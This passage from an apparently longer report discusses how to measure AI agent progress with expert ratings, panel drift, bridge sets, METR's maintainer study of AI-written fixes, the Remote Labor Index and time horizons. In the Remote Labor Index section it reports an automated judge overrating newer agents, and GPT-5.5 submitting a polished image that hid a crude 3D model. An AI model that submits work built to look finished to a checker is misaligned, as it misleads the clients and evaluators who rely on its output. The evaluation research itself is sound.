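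Africa and Voudouris took part in the survey and then reviewed the personality paper. A grader who has already predicted the result has a reason, perhaps unconscious, to find the prediction correct. Evaluators can easily avoid this by having different people predict and grade.

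## Using expert ratings to track progress over time

To tell whether agents are getting better, an evaluator needs scores for several generations of agents on the same tasks, which a case study of one or two attempts can't provide. Graded ratings can show improvement long before any agent finishes a task, but they depend on human standards, which may change from one year's panel to the next.

### Progress before the first success

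In the earlier ten-step example, an agent gets each step right with probability p, and the first failure ends the attempt. The last two columns of the table show how many attempts per agent an evaluator needs for an 80% chance of detecting the improvement at the 5% significance level.

| Change in p | Tasks finished | Mean steps done | Attempts needed, pass/fail | Attempts needed, counting steps |
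|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 0.7 | 0.1% to 2.8% | 1.0 to 2.3 | about 300 | 41 |
| 0.7 to 0.9 | 2.8% to 35% | 2.3 to 5.9 | 20 | 13 |
| 0.9 to 0.95 | 35% to 60% | 5.9 to 7.6 | 59 | 66 |

When agents almost never finish a task, tracking progress by counting the steps they complete takes about a seventh as many attempts as pass/fail scoring. Once they finish a third of the tasks, pass/fail scoring does slightly better.

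The figures assume that someone counts the steps without error. With the residual error from the five-attempt example, a three-person panel would need about 46 attempts per agent instead of 41, or 138 ratings. At 17 minutes each, those ratings would take 39 hours of expert time. If a program can check the final result, running 300 attempts may still be cheaper.

The same arithmetic underlies a dispute about whether AI abilities appear suddenly. In 2022, researchers described "emergent abilities", skills that small language models lacked and larger ones seemed to gain abruptly. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that many of these jumps came from the metric. An exact-match rule for a long sum requires every digit to be right, so when accuracy per digit rises steadily, the score stays flat for a long time and then climbs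 steeply. When they gave credit for partly correct answers, the improvement looked gradual. They also found that small models scored above zero on the exact-match rule once the test had enough questions to detect their rare correct answers.

Jason Wei, who led the 2022 paper, replied that people often want the exact answer, and 37 is no use to someone who asks for 15 + 23. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) raised a different objection in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*. On some tests, models stayed at chance level until their average error in predicting text fell below a threshold, and the jump remained when performance was scored with continuous metrics. A graded score can therefore reveal when a jump comes from the pass mark, but it won't make every sudden gain look gradual.

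Even the step count doesn't rise linearly with ability. In the table, p goes up by 0.2 in each of the first two rows, but the mean number of steps goes up by 1.3 and then by 3.6. An evaluator who saw only the step counts might conclude that progress had sped up.

Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) also used expert ratings to test directly for sudden gains. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, they collected over 60,000 evaluations by experienced workers on more than 6,000 workplace tasks. They found little evidence of abrupt jumps on narrow sets of tasks and concluded that AI mostly improves broadly and continuously. According to MIT Sloan, the workers judged whether each answer, without edits, was minimally sufficient, average or better than average, so an analyst can check whether the trend depends on which level counts as a pass. The tasks were text-based, though, and completion rates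 are more likely to jump on long agent tasks, where one early error can ruin everything after it.

### When the standard moves

Suppose one panel rates this year's agents and another rates next year's. In the five-attempt example, the variance in severity between raters was 0.7. If each panel has three members, the difference between the panels' average severity has a standard deviation of

√(2 × 0.7 / 3) = 0.68 points

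on the ten-point scale. About one time in seven, the two panels would differ by more than a full point even if the agents hadn't changed at all. Rating a thousand attempts instead of fifty doesn't help, because a panel's severity shifts every score it gives. Panels of ten would reduce the figure to 0.37, at more than three times the cost.

Hiring the same raters again avoids this problem, but their standards may change. A developer who has worked with better agents for a year may give a 5 to an attempt they would once have given a 7, which makes real progress look smaller. Tools change too. If raters estimate how much work is left for a person who takes over, better tools may shorten the remaining repairs more than they shorten the whole job, so the same half-finished attempt would score higher next year. The raters' brief should therefore list the tools that person can use.

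The remedy is a bridge set, a sample of old attempts that the new panel rates alongside new ones. The organiser blinds the raters as usual and also removes dates, so they can't easily tell old attempts from new ones. The difference between the old and new panels' scores for the old attempts is an estimate of how far the standard has moved.

For example, suppose last year's agent averaged 4.8 and this year's averages 5.2, an apparent gain of 0.4 points. Both panels rated a bridge set of 25 of last year's attempts, which averaged 4.6 with the old panel and 4.0 with the new one. The new panel is therefore 0.6 points stricter. Adding 0.6 to the new agent's score gives 5.8 on the old scale, a gain of 1.0 point.

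The correction also has an error, which is about 1/√B points for a bridge set of B attempts if the residual variance is 1.5, as in the five-attempt example. That is 0.32 points for ten attempts, 0.20 for 25 and 0.10 for 100. A bridge set of 25 attempts reduces the uncertainty about severity from 0.68 points to 0.20. Three raters would have to make 75 extra ratings in total, which would take about 21 hours at 17 minutes each or 75 hours at an hour each. For a study with 100 new attempts, this adds a quarter to the rating time.

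The organiser also has to prepare a year ahead if a new panel is going to re-rate old attempts. Raters can't inspect an old attempt if the website it changed has since been redesigned, so someone must save a working copy of the final state at the time. The old attempts should cover the whole scale. If last year's agents rarely got past a 4, the organiser can't use their attempts to check how the new panel rates work that the old panel would have given an 8, and may have to add partly finished work by people.

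Raters may still recognise old attempts, for example by their outdated software, and mark them down. The correction would then be too large.

Errors also build up if each panel re-rates only the previous year's attempts. If each year-to-year link has an error of 0.20 points, the error after four links is about 0.40. Having every panel re-rate some first-year attempts avoids most of this buildup, but those attempts will be less useful once they all look like failures at the first step.

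A bridge set can detect a change of standard, but the evaluator still has to decide which standard to use. An evaluator who wants to know whether agents have become more capable should convert all the scores to one scale. The new panel's stricter scores may be the right ones for judging whether today's clients would accept the work.

### Steps of unequal size

Averaging ratings assumes that the gap between a 1 and a 2 equals the gap between a 2 and a 3, which may not hold when the points on the scale are descriptions. Suppose 1 means little progress, 2 means about half done and 3 means finished, and two agents make four attempts each. If agent X gets 2, 2, 2 and 2 while agent Y gets 1, 1, 3 and 3, both average 2.

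| Numbers for the three levels | Agent X's mean | Agent Y's mean |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 1, 2, 5 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
| 1, 2.5, 3 | 2.5 | 2.0 |

The raters' judgments are the same in every row. The agents tie under the usual numbers, but Y wins if finishing is worth 5, and X wins if being half done is worth 2.5. Someone who needs finished work would choose the second row, and someone with staff to complete partial work might choose the third.

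Changing the numbers assigned to the rating levels can reverse some comparisons between agents, but not all. If a new agent reaches each level or higher in at least as large a share of attempts as the old agent, its mean rating will be at least as high under any numbering that keeps the levels in order. Evaluators should therefore publish the share of attempts at each level as well as the mean.

Claims that progress is speeding up are more fragile because they depend on the number given to each level. If three successive generations of agents score 1, 2 and 3, progress looks steady, but if the top level counts as 5 instead of 3, progress seems to accelerate. A scale based on working hours left has more even steps, but it measures a person's effort, and the last hour of a job may be much harder for an agent than the first.

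### Maintainers and tests on the same five models

METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) provides the most direct evidence on whether expert judgments and automatic tests show the same trend. A PR, or pull request, is a proposed change to a project's code, and merging it means accepting it. An earlier 18-task study by METR used one model and METR's own reviewers. In the 2026 study, four maintainers, the people who decide what goes into a project, reviewed 296 AI-written fixes for three open-source projects. The fixes came from five models released between mid-2024 (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) and the second half of 2025 (Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5).

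The maintainers didn't know whether a person or an AI had written a fix. They also reviewed 47 human fixes that the projects had already accepted, and they would have merged only 68% of them. METR divided each model's merge rate by 0.68 so that a model whose fixes did as well as the human ones would score 100%.

The table compares the share of fixes that passed the automatic tests with the share that maintainers would merge. The figures in brackets are standard errors.

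| Comparison | Tests higher by (points) | Tests rising faster by (points a year) |
|---|---|---|
| All models, adjusted for the human fixes | 24.2 (2.7) | 9.6 (5.5) |
| All models, unadjusted | 34.9 (2.2) | 15.5 (4.6) |
| Only models that led the field at release, adjusted | 20.6 (3.0) | 4.1 (12.1) |
| The scikit-learn project only, adjusted | 18.3 (4.6) | −12.1 (10.0) |
| The Sphinx project only, adjusted | 23.3 (4.1) | 21.4 (7.6) |

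The gap between maintainers' scores and test scores is large in every row, but it is much less certain that the two rise at different rates. In scikit-learn the maintainers' scores rose faster, and METR calls the evidence that they improve more slowly overall weak.

The adjusted and unadjusted differences together imply that test scores averaged about 58% and rose by 28 percentage points a year, while adjusted merge rates averaged about 33% and rose by 18 points a year. Progress as judged by the maintainers was therefore slower than progress on the tests in percentage points, but slightly faster relative to the averages, at 55% a year compared with 49%.

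METR's intervals don't include the uncertainty in the 68% figure. With 47 human fixes, the true figure could plausibly be between 55% and 81%, which would put the average gap between about 16 and 30 points. There would still be a gap across that range, but its size is less precisely known than it appears in the table.

Maintainers also rated how far each fix had got towards being mergeable, on a scale from 0% to 100%. This is close to an expert progress score, although each fix had only one reviewer. The human fixes averaged about 90%, and 85% of them scored at least 80%. Maintainers could therefore agree that a fix was nearly ready but disagree on whether to accept it.

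When METR counted a rating above 80% as a pass, the results hardly changed. Scores were still about half as high as under the tests, and they rose about ten points a year more slowly. But reducing the ratings to passes and failures discards most of the information a graded scale adds. METR also counted fixes that failed the tests as failures, and maintainers reviewed only 31 of them as a check, so the study doesn't show whether unsuccessful attempts got further over time.

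The share of fixes that maintainers accepted barely rose between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4, but many of the newer model's failures were less serious. Fewer of its fixes failed the tests, and more fell short only in code quality. A panel that rated how much work each fix still needed would probably have recorded this as progress.

The study avoids a shifting standard within its own data because the same maintainers reviewed work from different models in each batch. This would no longer hold if METR added new models later, and METR warns that projects' standards may change as agents write and review more code. The 47 human fixes won't change, so maintainers could then review them again as a bridge set, ideally mixed with some of the old AI fixes.

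### The Remote Labor Index since its launch

The Remote Labor Index has the longest published series of human judgments of projects that agents did without help. Its automation rate is the share of projects on which evaluators judged an agent's work at least as good as the freelancer's. The table lists the successive leaders and two other recent models from the leaderboard in Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, as of late July 2026. The number of projects is calculated from the rate.

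| Agent | Automation rate | Projects out of 240 |
|---|---|---|
| Manus, the best agent at launch in October 2025 | 2.5% | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 3.75% | 9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 with Claude Cowork | 4.17% | 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 20 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | 38 |

Reports differ slightly on the top score. In July 2026, Clark (2026) reported it as 16.1% in *Import AI 464*. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* explains that evaluators had scored only 218 of the 240 projects before the American government restricted access to Fable 5. If the agent had failed the other 22, its rate would have been 14.6%. The later figure of 15.8% fits 38 successes in 240 projects, which suggests that the team eventually scored the rest.

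Scale Labs gives no confidence intervals. Assuming the projects are a random sample, the 95% interval is roughly 1% to 5% for the launch score and 12% to 21% for Fable 5's. The overall rise is therefore too large to be due to chance, but the step from six projects to ten could be.

A series of best scores to date also can't go down. Gemini 3 Pro scored only 1.25%, less than several older systems, but the record stayed the same. Testing more agents makes it more likely that one will raise the record by luck.

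The agents' budgets and setup have changed a lot since launch, when each agent could spend up to $30 per project. According to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, the three newest models had $50 per project, or $150 for Fable 5, and up to 24 hours. They ran in their developers' own coding software, with added tools for operating graphical programs. A second agent criticised each result, and the first revised it until the second approved it or the money ran out.

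These changes are legitimate if the aim is to measure the best available agent, but they make the series a poor measure of how much the models alone improved. Running Claude Opus 4.5 again with the new software and budget would separate the effect of these changes from that of better models, but the center reports no such test.

It also doesn't say whether the same people judged the old and new work, or whether anyone rated old deliverables again. A shift in standards could explain part of the rise, but probably not most of it. Evaluators always compare the agent's work with the same freelancer's deliverable, which limits how far their standards can drift. In the launch study, Mazeika and colleagues checked 50 projects and found no wrongful rejections, which puts the rate below about 5.8%. Even at that error rate, the best launch agent's corrected score would have been only about 8%, roughly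 half of Fable 5's score.

A language-model judge can become less accurate as agents change, even if the judge itself stays the same. The Center for AI Safety built one and set its pass mark so that it matched the human verdicts on four earlier agents, which had a combined automation rate of 3.3%. The judge then passed far too much of the newer agents' work.

| Agent | Human evaluators | Automated judge |
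|---|---|---|
| Four earlier agents, combined | 3.3% | about 3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 17.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 18.8% |

Success rates rose to two or two and a half times the earlier level in people's ratings, but to about six times in the judge's. The judge's rules had stayed the same, but the work looked more finished than before. On an architecture project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to make an attractive picture of a bathroom, but the 3D model the picture was supposed to show was crude. To notice this, a rater has to open the 3D model in the right program, which the judge didn't do reliably.

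The judge still ranked the agents in nearly the same order as people did, with a rank correlation of 0.90. It may help decide which agents to send to human evaluators, but measuring the size of a trend requires human verdicts on each new generation.

### Pairwise rankings and time horizons

In the launch study of the Remote Labor Index, evaluators chose between two agents' work, and software converted their choices into Elo scores, which are best known from chess. An agent with a lead of d points has odds of 10^(d/400) to 1 of winning a comparison, so it wins about 64% of the time with a 100-point lead and about 91% with a 400-point lead.

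At launch, newer models consistently scored higher than older ones, even though all of them failed nearly every project. Comparing old and new work side by side also removes differences in how harshly evaluators rate, so a ranking needs no separate correction for them as long as evaluators keep comparing new agents with old ones.

An Elo score doesn't measure how much work is left. The Remote Labor Index helps by fixing the human freelancers' score at 1,000, but a client still can't estimate from an agent's score of 700 how many hours of repair to expect. The meaning of the score also changes as agents improve, because evaluators switch to comparing quality once both agents finish. A rising score may at first reflect fewer missing files and later better design.

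Pairwise comparisons give little information when one agent is much better than the other. If a new agent beats an old one on all 240 projects, its lead is probably at least 760 points, but the comparisons can't show whether it is 800 or 2,000. Comparing the new agent with a more recent predecessor would be more useful.

Time horizons avoid the floor by including very easy tasks. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, used 170 tasks that take skilled people from one second to 30 hours. For each agent, they fitted a curve for the chance of success:

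P(success) = σ(β × (log h − log t))

Here t is the time a skilled person needs, h is the agent's time horizon, and β sets how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The function σ turns any number into a probability and equals 0.5 at zero, so the agent has a 50% chance of success on tasks with t = h. GPT-2 (2019) had a horizon of two seconds, and OpenAI's o3 (2025) had one of about 110 minutes. Over that period, the horizon doubled about every 207 days.

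The method discards partial progress. Some tasks have graded scores, but Kwa and colleagues converted each score to a pass or a fail, with a pass mark based on human performance. When they used the graded scores instead, o3 was still above the long-run trend. But programs assigned those scores, so the check doesn't show whether expert ratings would give the same trend.

Kwa and colleagues trust the slope of the trend more than any one agent's time horizon, because an unusually easy set of tasks raises every agent's result. For the same reason, when a panel rates all generations of agents together, the trend in its ratings is more trustworthy than any one agent's rating.

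Human completion times also depend on who is timed. On some of METR's own software tasks, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the maintainers who knew the code. An evaluator who timed contractors on one task set and maintainers on another could create or hide several doublings in the measured time horizon.

The curve also fits only if success falls as tasks get longer. On the Remote Labor Index, the Center for AI Safety found that success rates were flat or rose slightly with the time a freelancer had needed. Agents could do some digital art or coding in minutes that takes people hours, but they failed at short jobs such as transcribing music. For a mixture of work like this, a panel rating or an automation rate describes the trend better than a time horizon.

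| Measure | If agents fail every task | If agents pass every task |
|---|---|---|
| Pass rate | Zero for all agents | 100% for all agents |
| Panel rating of progress | Still distinguishes agents, unless they all stop at the start | Top score for all agents |
| Pairwise ranking | Shows which got further, but not how close any came to finishing | Compares quality instead of progress |
| Time horizon | Only an upper limit, below the shortest task | Only a lower limit, near or beyond the longest task |

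A panel rating is most useful when agents often get partway through a task but seldom finish. Once agents finish regularly, the evaluator needs harder tasks. The evaluator should introduce these earlier, while ratings on the old tasks still differ between agents, so that at least one generation of agents attempts both sets.
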